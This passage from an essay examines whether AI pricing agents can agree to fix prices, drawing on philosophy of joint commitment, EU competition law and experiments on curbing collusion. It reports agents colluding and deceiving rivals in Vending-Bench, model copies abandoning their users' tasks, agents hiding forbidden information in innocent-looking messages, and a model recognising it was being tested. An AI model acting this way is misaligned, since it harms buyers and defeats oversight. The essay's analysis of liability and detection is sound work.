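In the message case, the proposal and acceptance look like expressions of readiness. Smith notes that, for Gilbert, making an agreement is enough to create a joint commitment. This is little help with software, because the dispute is about whether the agents have made an agreement. Some critics find a similar problem in the human case. They argue that Gilbert's explanation is circular if expressing readiness to each other is already something people do together.

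The difference between Bratman and Gilbert matters for the Vending-Bench episode in which GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the minimum price it had proposed. If Sol planned this from the start, then on Bratman's account the sellers never shared an intention to keep to the minimum, because Sol never intended to. On Gilbert's account, Sol's open proposal probably committed it whatever it privately planned, and Claude Opus 5 was entitled to complain. The accounts also disagree if Sol was sincere at first and changed its mind later. As Smith explains, anyone can end a shared intention of Bratman's kind by dropping their own part, but Gilbert's joint commitment lasts until the parties fulfil it or agree to end it.

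### Giving someone an assurance

Scanlon's account of promising, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), depends on assurance. Under what he calls Principle F, a person must do something if

1. they have deliberately led somebody to expect that they will do it,
2. they know that the other person wants to be assured of this,
3. they were trying to give that assurance and have good reason to think they succeeded, and
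4. both people know all this, and each knows that the other does.

The obligation disappears if the other person consents or there is some special justification for not performing.

A promise can bind you even if the other person did not change their plans because of it. Pomona College's course notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023) describe Scanlon's example of a man who asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would not have acted differently without the promise, but he wanted the assurance. The notes also contrast Principle F with Scanlon's weaker principles about misleading people. If you have merely given somebody the wrong idea about what you will do, warning them can be enough, whereas a promise requires you to do what you said.

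In the silent case, B's agent may come to expect a high price from A, but A's agent has not tried to assure it of anything. In the message case, A's agent has a reason to want an assurance, because A would lose profit by raising its price alone. If B's agent wrote "agreed" to get A to raise its price, it provided that assurance.

It is less clear that A's agent has reason to believe the assurance. Thomas Hobbes thought that "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain people's ambition and greed unless some power can enforce their promises, and no court will enforce a price-fixing pact. A's agent may trust B's agent because of its record, or because B would lose money by cheating. If only the threat of retaliation makes the assurance credible, A's agent is relying on B's incentives rather than on the assurance itself.

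| Account | What it requires | Case 1 (silent) | Case 2 (message) | Does it create an obligation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Matching expectations and preferences, as common knowledge | Fails, but may fit Sugden's broader account | Common knowledge is easier, but the preferences still don't fit | Not by itself |
| Bratman | Interlocking intentions, as common knowledge | Fails | Holds if the agents have intentions and mean what they write | Often, but not always |
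| Gilbert | Open expressions of readiness to commit together | Fails | Holds outwardly | Yes, but not a moral one |
| Scanlon | An assurance deliberately given to someone who wants it | Fails | Holds if the agents can know and intend things | Yes, a moral one |

### Does sharing an intention create an obligation?

Bratman agrees that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but he explains these by Scanlon's principle, because people who plan something together normally give each other assurances. He thinks two people could share an intention without owing each other anything, and gives the example of a pillager and a plunderer who raid a village together. The pillager can't hold the plunderer to account for not searching hard enough for loot, because nobody can have an obligation to help rob a village, yet the two are plainly acting together. Gilbert replies that the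 plunderer does have an obligation to the pillager, but not a moral one. She thinks such obligations exist even if one person coerced the other into joining.

If Bratman is right, two AI agents could share an intention to keep prices high without being able to owe each other anything, so doubts about their moral status would be no reason to deny that they had agreed. If Gilbert is right, agents that can't have obligations can't share an intention either. But the obligations she describes don't require a moral sense, so an agent might be able to have them without being a moral agent. It would have to understand that it could not withdraw alone and that the other party was entitled to complain.

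Gilbert's view depends partly on what ordinary people think they are doing when they act together. *Intuitions about Joint Commitment* (Michael and Butterfill, 2022) tested this by giving each of 92 people one of three stories. In the first, Ned and Olive are carrying out a plan to hike to the top of a hill. In the second, they had the same plan, but each has secretly decided to go only halfway. In the third, they never had a joint plan. At the end of each story, Olive tells a friend that "our intention is to hike to the top of the hill." The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

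| Story | Olive's statement is accurate | They have a commitment to reach the top |
|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | 4.56 | 4.08 |
| Joint plan, both secretly gave up | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| No joint plan | 2.86 | 2.89 |

On Gilbert's account, the secret changes of mind should make no difference, because neither hiker has released the other. Participants instead treated the second story much like the third. Their answers about accuracy are weak evidence, because Olive was hiding her own change of mind and participants may have rated her lower for being dishonest. The answers about commitment are harder for Gilbert to explain. A second experiment, which had 91 participants and used simpler wording, gave similar results.

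Participants' answers about whether the hikers had an *obligation* hardly differed between the stories. Michael and Butterfill suggest that the word may be too strong for a casual hike. They also discuss a 2021 study by Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, in which people seemed to think that someone who drops out of a joint activity should tell their partner but need not ask permission. That study asked whether people "should" give notice but whether they "have to" ask permission, so the wording may explain the difference.

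On this evidence, people do not generally think that a shared plan binds them until everyone agrees to end it. This favours Bratman's view, so the messaging agents could share an intention even if neither can be bound. However, the agents have given each other explicit assurances, which Ned and Olive may not have done, so Scanlon's principle could still apply to the agents.

### Whether software can be wronged or held to account

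If nothing mattered to B's agent, an obligation to it would make little sense. Several philosophers base the power to make promises on the interests of the people involved. David Owens thinks that people often want the authority to decide what somebody else will do, apart from any practical benefit. Seana Shiffrin thinks that promises help people form relationships on equal terms. A pricing program has no obvious interest in such authority or relationships. When A undercuts B, B's owners lose the money, while B's agent records a lower profit.

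If this objection means that only beings with feelings can receive promises, it also rules out promises to companies and universities, which people make routinely. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz bases the power to promise on its value for cooperation and expressly allows institutions to have it, though he thinks the explanation is somewhat different for them. A defender of artificial agents could take a *functional* view, on which an agent counts as a party if it can keep track of commitments, act on them and respond when others break them.

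Philip Pettit takes a functional view of groups. Suppose three colleagues will take a train only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails a different test, so all three oppose taking it. But two of the three think it passes any given test, so the group will take the train if it follows the majority's judgment on each one. Pettit concludes that such a group can have a mind of its own. Critics answer that the members' own intention to keep the group's decisions consistent explains the result. Even if Pettit is right, artificial agents differ from groups such as firms. A promise to a firm matters to its owners, staff and customers, but the only people to whom a promise to B's agent could matter in this way are those connected with B.

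A party to a moral agreement must also be able to answer for breaking it, as people can by explaining themselves, apologising and making amends. An LLM agent can write an apology, but it has no money of its own to pay compensation, and it's doubtful that it can feel guilty.

On a functional view, it may be enough that a complaint changes the agent's behaviour for the right reason. The silent agents change their behaviour when a rival retaliates, but only because undercutting has become unprofitable. Sue's complaint gives Jack a different kind of reason, namely that he was supposed to be walking with her. To test whether an agent responds to reasons of this kind, researchers could have it break a pact, prevent its rival from retaliating, and then send it a complaint. In a control group, the agent would receive the same complaint without having agreed to anything. If it restored its price only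 when it had made the pact, it would be responding to the pact and not just to profit or pressure.

The July round of Vending-Bench is mixed evidence on this point, since Opus accused Sol of manipulation but soon matched Sol's price. An agent that passed the test would arguably be bound in Gilbert's sense. Moral obligation in Scanlon's sense also requires someone with an interest in being able to rely on the promise, because the obligation protects that interest.

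The agents might instead only represent A and B, who are the true parties. This deals with both objections, because the firms can lose money, pay compensation and explain themselves. This view fits the bicycle sale between Rowan and Celine, who had both asked their agents to trade for them. But in the message case, A told its agent only to maximise profit. Nobody at A set out to assure B of anything, so A does not meet Scanlon's conditions, and nobody at either firm expressed a readiness to be committed with the other. If A and B are the only possible parties, they have no moral agreement unless somebody at each firm learns of the pact and goes along with it.

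This view fits even less well when agents make deals against their users' wishes. In Anthropic's experiment with three copies of a model, the losers of a contest abandoned the tasks their users had set. The users can hardly have been the parties to that deal, so either the agents bound themselves or nobody was bound.

### Memory, copies and replacements

A promise also needs a party that lasts until it is time to perform. Suppose A's agent relies on its own notes, as the GPT-4 pricing agents did, and agrees with B's agent on Monday to charge the high price. If A's staff delete the notes on Tuesday, the model stays the same but has no record of the pact.

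Forgetting a promise doesn't release a person from it, although it may excuse them for breaking it. Smith's comparison of Bratman and Gilbert helps explain why the two would treat the deleted notes differently. Bratman's kind of shared intention exists only while the parties have the right intentions, so it ends when A's agent loses its plan. Gilbert's joint commitment is more like a promise. It depends on a past act and continues until someone fulfils or properly cancels it. On Gilbert's account, A's agent could therefore still be committed on Tuesday, but it wouldn't act on the commitment until B's agent or somebody else reminded it.

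It is harder to say who is bound when an agent has been copied. Suppose A runs a second copy of its agent for another shop. If A made the copy before the pact, the copy is like an identical twin, and one twin's promise doesn't bind the other. If A made the copy afterwards and included the agent's notes, both have the same record of writing to B's agent. It seems arbitrary to say that only one of them promised, but if both did, B's agent has gained a second promisor without anyone making a new promise. Gilbert's rule about withdrawal is also hard to apply, because it's unclear whether one copy can agree to end the pact on behalf of the other.

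Suppose that A replaces the model with one from a different developer and gives it the old notes. The new model can read that "we" agreed to charge the high price, but it never agreed to anything. Similarly, a new sales manager who ignored such a note would not be breaking a personal promise, though the firm might be breaking its own.

The best functional reply is that the party is the continuing role of setting A's prices, together with its records, rather than the model or a particular run of it. Companies keep their commitments through staff changes in much the same way. A deployer could make the role fairly stable by keeping a permanent log and requiring every new model to follow it. But then the continuity comes from A, which decides what to keep, how many copies to run and when to replace them. This makes A look like the real party, even though A never agreed to the pact.

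None of this prevents an agent from being bound for a short time. Lost memory is not a problem when two agents make a deal and carry it out in a single conversation, though it is a serious one for a price pact meant to last for months.

### Promises to do wrong

Even if the agents could bind each other, a pact to overcharge buyers might not be the kind of agreement that can bind them. *Promising to Do Wrong* mentions the *problem of wicked promises*, which is whether promising to steal or kill gives somebody any more reason to do it.

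Suppose two human sales managers at A and B agree to charge the high price, and A's manager then undercuts B. On Bratman's view of the village raid, B's manager has no moral claim to the high price. Under Scanlon's principle, the harm to buyers would probably count as a special justification for breaking the promise. Gilbert would let B's manager complain, but she doesn't think this makes undercutting morally wrong. All three can therefore accept that A's manager was morally free to cut the price, and they disagree only about whether B's manager had any standing to object.

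Loyalty does not seem to give the managers a better defence. Stroud, another philosopher, has suggested that people engaged in a shared activity may sometimes put it ahead of their duties to outsiders, such as the duty to help them. But a cartel harms its customers, which goes beyond failing to help them. In the payoff table, the two sellers together earn 12 instead of 8, and the extra 4 comes from buyers who never agreed to the arrangement.

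Even if the promise had no force, A's manager could still wrong B's manager by deceiving B, proposing the high price only to lure B into raising its own, as Sol may have done with its rivals. The honest way to leave the cartel would be to tell B that the deal is off. This would also help buyers, because B would have less reason to keep its price high. Competition law can reward a similar step, such as the public distancing that the *Eturas* ruling allows for.

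People blame members of human cartels for what they do to buyers, even though the members probably have no moral duty to keep the agreed price. So even if AI agents can't make morally binding promises, it doesn't follow that they can't form a cartel, since the same reasoning would excuse human price-fixers. European courts don't require a moral bond either.

Blame requires someone who could understand the harm to buyers and could have refused to take part. The two sales managers easily meet this condition, but it is much more doubtful that A's and B's agents do, even though Claude Fable 5 called price fixing unethical in its private reasoning.

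People can also deserve blame for harm they cause together without any agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on shared agency describes people who severely damage the environment as a side effect of their separate projects. No one intends the damage, and each person's contribution may be too small to notice. Two human sellers who keep prices high by watching each other are in a worse moral position than these polluters, because each can see that their price helps keep the other's high. The silent agents of A and B may not understand this, but a manager who looked at the prices could.

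## Making the firms that deploy agents liable

A court can hold a firm responsible for its software's conduct without deciding whether the software can intend, promise or agree. Competition law already holds companies responsible when employees break the rules without telling anyone.

### Employees and outside contractors

In European competition law, a company is liable for its employees' infringements even if its managers knew nothing about them. Knapp (2018), in *Liability for Anti-Competitive Conduct of a Third Party under EU Competition Law*, traces the rule to *Musique Diffusion française* (1983). The Court of Justice held in that case that a fine does not require "action by, or even knowledge on the part of" the company's principal managers, only that the person who acted had authority to act for the company. Company A is therefore liable if one of its salespeople secretly sends price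 plans to company B. The rule treats employees as part of the company because they work under its direction, take no financial risk and don't trade on their own behalf.

Different rules apply to outside contractors. The leading case is *VM Remonts* (2016), in which a Latvian company hired a law firm to prepare its bid for a public contract. The law firm passed the work to a consultancy, which had also agreed to prepare bids for two competitors. According to a Wolters Kluwer legal blog, the consultancy used the first company's bid to write the other two without telling that company. Latvia's competition authority fined all three bidders.

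The Court of Justice held that the acts of an independent contractor do not automatically count as its client's. The client is liable only if

1. it actually directed or controlled the contractor,
2. it knew what the contractor and the competitors were aiming at and meant to contribute, or
3. it could reasonably have foreseen their anticompetitive acts and accepted the risk.

A client does not meet the second condition if the contractor used its confidential information without telling it. The first company did not have to pay its fine in the end.

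Advocate General Wathelet, who advised the Court on the case, had proposed a stricter rule. As Sanchez-Graells explains in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, the client would have been liable unless it produced convincing evidence that the contractor had gone beyond its assigned task, that the client had taken precautions when choosing and monitoring the contractor, and that the client had responded properly on discovering the problem. The Court instead left the burden of proof with the competition authority.

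The third condition is controversial. Sanchez-Graells argues that it can never sensibly apply to a contractor's client. The Court adapted it from *Anic*, where the company had attended cartel meetings and could judge from them what the other members were likely to do. A client that attends no meetings has no comparable basis for judging this. Knapp adds that the condition seems to require companies to monitor their contractors closely, which few have the staff or expertise to do.

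These criticisms are less persuasive for AI agents. A company can put an agent through a hundred simulated tenders before deploying it, which it can't do with a consultant. It can also read published test results, such as those from Vending-Bench, which may give it a specific reason to foresee collusion.

### Attributing an agent's messages

A's agent resembles an employee more than a contractor because it works on A's instructions, takes no financial risk and keeps none of the profit. The Court's separate rule in *VM Remonts* is for businesses that sell their services independently, and the agent isn't a business. Its freedom to choose its own tactics makes little difference, since employees such as sales directors have that freedom too. The law firm Bristows explains that a contractor is under its client's control if it has little or no autonomy over how it runs its affairs, and an LLM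 agent has no affairs of its own.

A also could not easily disown its agent on the ground that B uses the same model. In *Voestalpine* (2015), a metal producer used a sales agent in Italy who also worked for another member of the cartel. The EU's General Court still treated the agent as part of the producer, because he followed strict instructions and bore no financial risk from the contracts.

The contractor rule would apply if A bought its prices from an outside service. That service would be a separate business, so A would be liable only if one of the three conditions were met. Adding more companies to the supply chain would not necessarily protect A, because the Court applied the same conditions to a consultancy that the bidder had not hired directly.

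In the message case, a court could attribute the messages to A but would still have to decide whether A cooperated *knowingly*. Negligence doesn't establish an infringement, though it can be enough for a fine once there is one.

In the silent case, there is nothing unlawful to attribute to A. Van Bael & Bellis (2023), a law firm summarising the European Commission's guidelines, describes the independent use of a pricing tool with public data as lawful in principle. Holding A liable in this case would require a rule that doesn't depend on an agreement.

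### Four rules and one decision

Suppose A can pay 100,000 to test its agent before using it. Without testing, there is a 30% chance that the agent will coordinate with B's and cost buyers 2 million. Testing, and fixing what it reveals, cuts the chance to 5%. The expected harm falls by 500,000, from 600,000 to 100,000, so testing is clearly worthwhile.

A may still decide against testing. If buyers or regulators catch only one case in ten, and A pays for the harm only when caught, its expected bill is 60,000 without testing and 10,000 with it. Testing therefore saves A 50,000 but costs 100,000. Treble damages, which private plaintiffs can win in American antitrust cases, raise these expected bills to 180,000 and 30,000. Testing then saves A 150,000, which is more than it costs.

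These figures assume *strict liability*, under which A pays however careful it was. The table compares this with three other rules.

| Rule | When A pays, if caught | Saving from testing, single damages | Saving from testing, treble damages | Does A test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing use only | If it knew about the coordination | None | None | No |
| Negligence | If it failed to test | 60,000 | 180,000 | Only with treble damages |
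| Strict liability | Always | 50,000 | 150,000 | Only with treble damages |
| Developer or vendor liability | Never | None | None | No, but the developer might |

If A is liable only for knowing use, it has a reason not to test its agent, because a bad result would give it the knowledge that makes it liable. The doctrine of wilful blindness would not apply to a manager who never suspected anything. Requiring knowledge is better suited to criminal cases, where it matters most not to punish people who did not know what was happening.

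Under a negligence rule, a court asks whether A took reasonable care. An American test, set out by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Testing costs 100,000 and prevents an expected 500,000 in harm, so A should have tested. If A tested and the agents coordinate anyway, A owes nothing and buyers bear the remaining loss. Testing therefore saves A slightly more than it would under strict liability.

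The duty would have to include monitoring, since a learning agent can change after its launch. A court would also have to decide how much testing is enough, and firms might settle for a cheap test that finds nothing. But a regulator could ask for a firm's test records without first detecting collusion. If it inspected one firm in five and imposed a fine of 600,000 for not testing, skipping the test would cost a firm 120,000 on average.

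Strict liability avoids arguments about how much care was enough. It also gives A a reason to take precautions that a court would not think to require, and to consider whether it needs the agent at all. But the law has to specify what A is strictly liable for. In the message case, this could be the agents' exchange of price promises. In the silent case, it would have to be something like a price above the competitive level, and Posner's objection to banning tacit collusion would then apply again.

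The strongest reason to make developers liable is that one developer's tests can protect many markets. If ten deployers in separate markets each posed the same risk as A, one round of testing that protected all ten would save the developer 500,000 even with single damages. But the developer doesn't write A's instructions or know A's market, and Fish and colleagues found that small changes in the instructions can move prices. If only the developer paid damages, A would have no reason to choose its instructions carefully. It would be better to make developers liable for tendencies they could have found in general testing, and deployers liable for how they use the model.

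Existing law covers some vendors. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice held a consultancy liable for organising a cartel's meetings, helping to settle its disputes and passing around confidential data, although it sold nothing in the cartel's market. But the consultancy knew what the cartel was for, which puts it in a very different position from a developer that licenses a general-purpose model to A and B without knowing that they compete.

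The example has so far left out A's profit from high prices. Suppose half of the 2 million that buyers lose goes to A. Testing also lowers A's expected gain from coordination from 300,000 to 50,000, which brings the total cost of testing to A to 350,000. Under strict liability, damages would have to be seven times the harm for testing to pay. With treble damages, testing would pay only if the authorities caught almost one case in four.

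### What precautions achieve

The drop from 30% to 5% was an assumption. Several experiments have measured what particular precautions do, and written prohibitions have performed worst.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of LLM agents run two firms that each decided how much of two products to make. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in one product. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe) by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the competitive level. They used three models, in same-model and mixed pairs, for 90 runs under each condition.

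| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written ban in the instructions | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Enforced sanctions | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The ban prevented severe collusion in at most five of the 90 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its effect also varied by model. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok-4 Fast agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini agents.

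Under the third condition, a monitoring program looked for signs of market division and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines ranged from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, subject to a minimum, and the agents were notified of their status every round. Monitoring worked much better than the ban, but the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, which is far more enforcement than real firms face. Under the paper's test for deterrence, the chance of a sanction times its size must at least equal the gain from colluding. If the authorities sanction one case in ten, the sanction must be at least ten times the gain.

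The program also used some of the researchers' own measures of collusion. Agents could have learned to avoid the behavior those measures detect while keeping prices high in some other way. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines may account for part of the drop.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested similar measures on prices. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents competed in Fish and colleagues' market, with the instructions that had produced the higher prices. On average, prices rose 57% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. A warning that the market was monitored cut this to 24%. A third version reduced the agents' reported profits to represent expected damages. The reduction grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, and prices rose only 8% of the way. Each version had only seven runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

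The agents did not have the formula for the damages, and their plans showed no clear sign that they had detected a regulator. A deployer could copy this method by deducting its expected legal costs from the profit figures it gives its agent. Otherwise the agent has no incentive to avoid those costs, because the firm pays the damages and the agent's profit figures don't include them.

Garra cites a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which damages lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine does not. A fixed fine is the same whether the cartel overcharges by 5% or 50%, so it gives members no reason to keep their price down.

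Rewording the goal lowered prices even more than the warning did. When the instructions included the reminder that a lower price usually sells more, average prices were below the competitive level without any regulation. GPT-4 agents with the same reminder had priced above that level, so a deployer can't assume that wording that works for one model will work for another. Adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level also pushed the agents' prices below the competitive benchmark for the new market, but a deployer can't add a competitor to its own market.

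Developers can also change the model itself. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o further on a small set of examples from economic games. They trained one version to pursue its own interest and another, the "moral" version, to also consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Each version then competed against a copy of itself in a market where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93.

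| Agent | Price, profit-focused instructions | Price, competitive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Extra training lowered prices, but under the profit-focused instructions even the moral version's prices stayed well above the competitive level. It is also unclear why the moral version charged less, because two sellers who ask what would happen if they acted alike, and consider only their own profits, should both charge the monopoly price. The result shows that training can affect prices, but with only three runs per pairing it is a poor guide to which values a developer should train.

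None of these experiments let the agents write to each other, so they don't show whether a written ban would prevent the explicit offers in the message case. A model may recognise a price-fixing email more easily than it notices that its own prices are too high. The best evidence on messages comes from Vending-Bench, where Claude Opus 5.5 rejected collusion and Opus 5 did not. Choosing a different model may therefore be one of the more effective precautions a deployer can take.

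### The CMA's advice to firms

In March 2026 the CMA published steps that firms "may consider taking" to stay within competition law. These include training staff, not sharing sensitive information with competitors (whether directly or through shared software or consultants), and making sure that competitors' confidential information does not influence their own prices. Firms should also take "extreme care" when discussing pricing algorithms with rivals. A firm that could reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential data may be breaking the law even if nobody told it that the recommendation did.

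The CMA warns that an ordinary audit of the algorithm may not be enough for language models. It suggests stress-testing the wording of prompts and adding explicit constraints against collusion. The experiments strongly support stress-testing, because small changes in wording had large effects. They give much less support to explicit constraints, and a firm that adds a ban but never checks the resulting prices has probably achieved little.

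In the message case, a deployer could go further and block its pricing agent from contacting competitors. This would be safer than screening messages for forbidden content. The CMA cites research by Motwani and co-authors in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather.

The guidance does not create a duty to test, but a court applying a negligence rule could use it as a starting point for deciding what a careful firm would do. The CMA can also catch more cases by paying up to £250,000 for information about cartels and through its leniency policy, which now covers firms that report exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm. In the example, if the share of cases caught rose from one in ten to one in five, testing would save A 100,000 even with single damages, exactly the cost of testing. British fines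 can be much larger, at up to 10% of annual turnover.

### Objections to deployer liability

A firm can find out whether an agent raises prices without understanding why it does. Deployers may complain that they can't foresee what an agent will learn, and the French and German competition authorities distinguish algorithms whose strategy people can work out from the code from those that people can hardly interpret. But ignorance is a weak excuse when a basic check is so cheap. Garra's whole series of experiments cost about $100 in model fees, though a realistic test would cost more, especially in staff time.

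The complaint is stronger when an agent passes reasonable tests and then behaves differently. It may meet a kind of rival that the tests did not include, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Under a negligence rule, A would be liable only if it failed to monitor the agent. Under strict liability, A would be liable even if it had monitored the agent. The argument for making A pay is that, unlike the buyers, it chose to use the agent and profited from it.

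A second objection is that A's agent can't keep prices high alone. If B's agent had undercut it, buyers would not have suffered the same harm. The same is true of human cartels, whose members can't use it as an excuse. But splitting the damages weakens each firm's incentive to be careful. If A and B each pay half of the treble damages, testing saves A only 75,000 and is no longer worth the cost. Regulators could deal with this by fining each firm separately for failing to test.

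Sometimes the firms don't deserve equal blame. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that an ordinary learning program can charge high prices because its rival draws prices from a well-chosen lottery. If A ran the learning program and B ran the lottery, a negligence rule would not hold A liable if A had tested its program against a reasonable range of rivals, but it could still hold B liable.

Liability may also discourage useful software. The CMA notes that pricing algorithms can lower costs, respond faster to changes in supply and demand, and help new firms enter a market. Suppose A's agent is worth 120,000 to A and another 150,000 to its customers. Under strict liability with treble damages, A would expect to pay 130,000 (100,000 for testing and 30,000 in damages), so it would give up the agent. That would be a loss overall, because the total benefit of 270,000 exceeds the combined 200,000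 cost of testing and remaining harm. Under a negligence rule, A would pay only for testing and keep the agent.

Negligence can lead to the opposite mistake. If the customers' benefit were only 20,000, A would still keep the agent even though it would do more harm than good. Lawmakers therefore have to judge which mistake is more likely. Negligence seems better for pricing tools that use only public data, because losing useful software seems the greater danger there. Strict liability is easier to justify for agents that can write to competitors, since few firms need that ability to set a price.

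Small firms need some protection under either rule. If a shop's agent could cost buyers at most 50,000, the same reduction in risk would prevent only 12,500 of expected harm, so reasonable care would not require a test costing 100,000. But a vendor supplying a thousand such shops could prevent 12.5 million of expected harm, so the duty to test should fall on the vendor.

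## Changing what the law counts as an agreement

Making deployers liable does not settle the silent case, because A's agent has done nothing unlawful that a court could attribute to A. Some reformers would therefore widen the definition of agreement, and others would stop requiring an agreement at all. Their proposals differ mainly in what a buyer or regulator would have to prove.

### Reviving tacit agreement

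Some antitrust lawyers think American courts could address the silent case without a new statute. Section 1 of the Sherman Act already covers tacit agreements, and Sethi argues that separate pricing programs can form one without communicating.

Sethi thinks software removes the problems of proof and remedy that lead courts to tolerate tacit collusion between people. Experts can inspect or test a program, which they can't do with a manager's mind. A court can then order the firm to delete or retrain the program, without having to set the firm's prices or hide them from customers.

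On this view, firms make an unlawful agreement when they coordinate by avoidable means that don't benefit customers and that courts can practically prohibit. In *United States v. Foley* (1979), one of Sethi's examples, the host of a private dinner for estate agents in Washington, D.C. announced that he would raise his commission from 6% to 7% and did not care what the others did. Several of them then raised theirs too. Nobody had promised anything, but the announcement was useful only to competitors, so a court could forbid it without affecting honest trade. Sethi considers running a collusive program the same kind of avoidable step.

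The comparison works better for the message case than for the silent case. The host told his rivals what he planned to charge, as A's agent does when it writes to B's, whereas the silent agents only post prices that customers need to see. Sethi answers that customers need to know the prices but not how the program responds to a rival's prices.

Precedent is a further obstacle. In 2010 the Third Circuit said that conscious parallelism alone does not prove a violation, both because it is not an agreement and because courts have no good remedy for it. Better remedies address only the second reason. Sethi replies that sellers who knowingly follow each other already have a meeting of minds in the ordinary sense, as both Turner and Posner accepted, so practical difficulties are the only real reason to excuse them. This is a reasonable account of the economics, but a trial judge bound by the Third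 Circuit would have trouble adopting it.

Sethi would judge pricing programs case by case. Buyers would first have to show that a program coordinates prices. The firm could then point to benefits, such as faster adjustment to changes in demand, but it would lose if a different program could provide the same benefits without coordinating prices.

### Banning certain kinds of program

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed a more direct rule. The law would ban pricing programs with certain properties, whether or not their users had agreed to anything, and a regulator would only have to prove that a firm's program had one of those properties. To identify these properties, researchers would run learning programs in simulated markets and look for features that are common in programs that reach high prices and rare in those that reach competitive ones. They would then check that banning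 these features brought prices down.

Harrington thinks that the properties that promote collusion "seem quite distinct from those that enhance efficiency", and Sethi relies on this claim too. Price matching shows why it may be wrong. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Amazon programmed its retail software never to cut prices first but to match rivals' discounts immediately. In 2017 Walmart introduced discounts for customers who collected their orders, and Amazon's software matched them. Walmart then withdrew the discounts on hundreds of thousands of products. If the allegation is true, the same rule lowered prices for some shoppers for a while and then discouraged Walmart's discounts.

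### Reading the code

Sethi would have experts read the code of a program with fixed rules to see whether it makes the firm's price depend on a rival's. A rule that lowers the price when the firm's own sales fall would pass this test.

Two booksellers on Amazon show what an expert might find. Each day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, calculates that both prices rose by about 27% a day. At that rate, the price of a $106 book would reach $23 million in about 52 days, and the price of this book passed $23 million before either seller intervened.

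A rule that sets a seller's price at 0.998 times its rival's undercuts the rival by 0.2%, yet Sethi calls it an unambiguous example of coordination. If both sellers use the rule, each round of changes lowers prices by about 0.4% until they reach the sellers' minimums. Nearly the same rule helped push the textbook's price into the millions because the other program set its price 27% above its rival's. An expert who reads only one firm's code may therefore be unable to tell whether it raises prices.

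Code is less informative about learning agents. An expert could in principle read a Q-learning program's responses from its table, but a large language model has no comparable table. People can read the model's instructions, but Fish and colleagues found that innocent-sounding instructions can produce high prices.

### Forcing a price cut

Sethi would test learning agents in the way that Calvano and colleagues tested theirs. Applied to A's agent, the test might go as follows.

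1. Copy the agent, including its instructions and memory.
2. Run the copy in a simulated market with costs and demand like A's, and let prices settle.
3. Force the rival to cut its price for one period.
4. Record how far A's agent cuts its own price, and how long it takes to raise it again.
5. Repeat the run without the forced cut, to check that something else didn't cause the change.

In the fourth step, as in the tests for intention, a cut that merely matches the rival's is weak evidence of punishment.

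Even an accurate test can mislead regulators if they apply it to every pricing agent. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents punish price cuts, and the test catches 90% of those 50 but wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It then flags 45 agents that punish and 95 that don't, so about two-thirds of the flagged firms are innocent. If regulators test only agents from markets with suspiciously high prices, and half of those agents punish price cuts, only one in ten flagged firms is innocent. Sethi proposes testing only after evidence of parallel conduct emerges, which is safer.

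An LLM agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test, as Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench. Investigators could make recognition less likely by giving the agent the real records of A up to a certain day and changing only B's latest price. This would show the agent's first response, but not whether it would later return to the high price, because the real records after that day would no longer match what had happened in the test.

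The test also misses high prices that don't depend on threats. In Jun Yeong Lee's markets, agents that had settled on a high price mostly ignored a rival's price cut, so many of them would pass. A seller that picks its prices at random from a fixed distribution would always pass, because it never responds to what rivals do.

If an agent fails, Sethi suggests two remedies. One is for a court to forbid the agent to use rivals' past prices, since the 2020 programs could not punish price cuts when they had no memory. But Sethi would still let the agent respond to "current or recent prices". That exception would permit the ordinary programs in the experiment, which learned to punish cuts while remembering only the last period's prices. Without the exception, the agent couldn't respond to real competition. Schwartz adds that AI systems can often reconstruct information that people have hidden from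 them. In the payoff table, for example, A's agent can infer that B has cut its price when A's profit drops from 6 to 1.

The other remedy is to reduce the agent's reward when its strategy looks collusive. Garra's experiment with simulated damages suggests this can work, though it penalised high prices rather than a particular strategy. Schwartz doubts that regulators could fairly apply a penalty for influencing rivals, because a seller may raise its price to invite others to follow or to find out what customers will pay.

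### Comparing prices as more firms subscribe

For the shared-service case, Sethi endorses another of Harrington's tests, which measures whether subscribers' average price rises as a larger share of the market subscribes. If the service advises each firm independently, that price should not depend on how many others subscribe. If the service coordinates subscribers, a few of them can't charge much because outsiders will undercut them, but the price can approach the monopoly level once every firm has joined.

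An economist would need to know when each firm subscribed, what it charged, and how costs and demand changed. Suppose that, after adjusting for costs and demand, subscribing hotels charge $100 a night when two hotels in ten subscribe, $108 when six do, and $120 when all ten do. This pattern would count as evidence of an agreement, and Sethi would bar the hotels from continuing to use the service.

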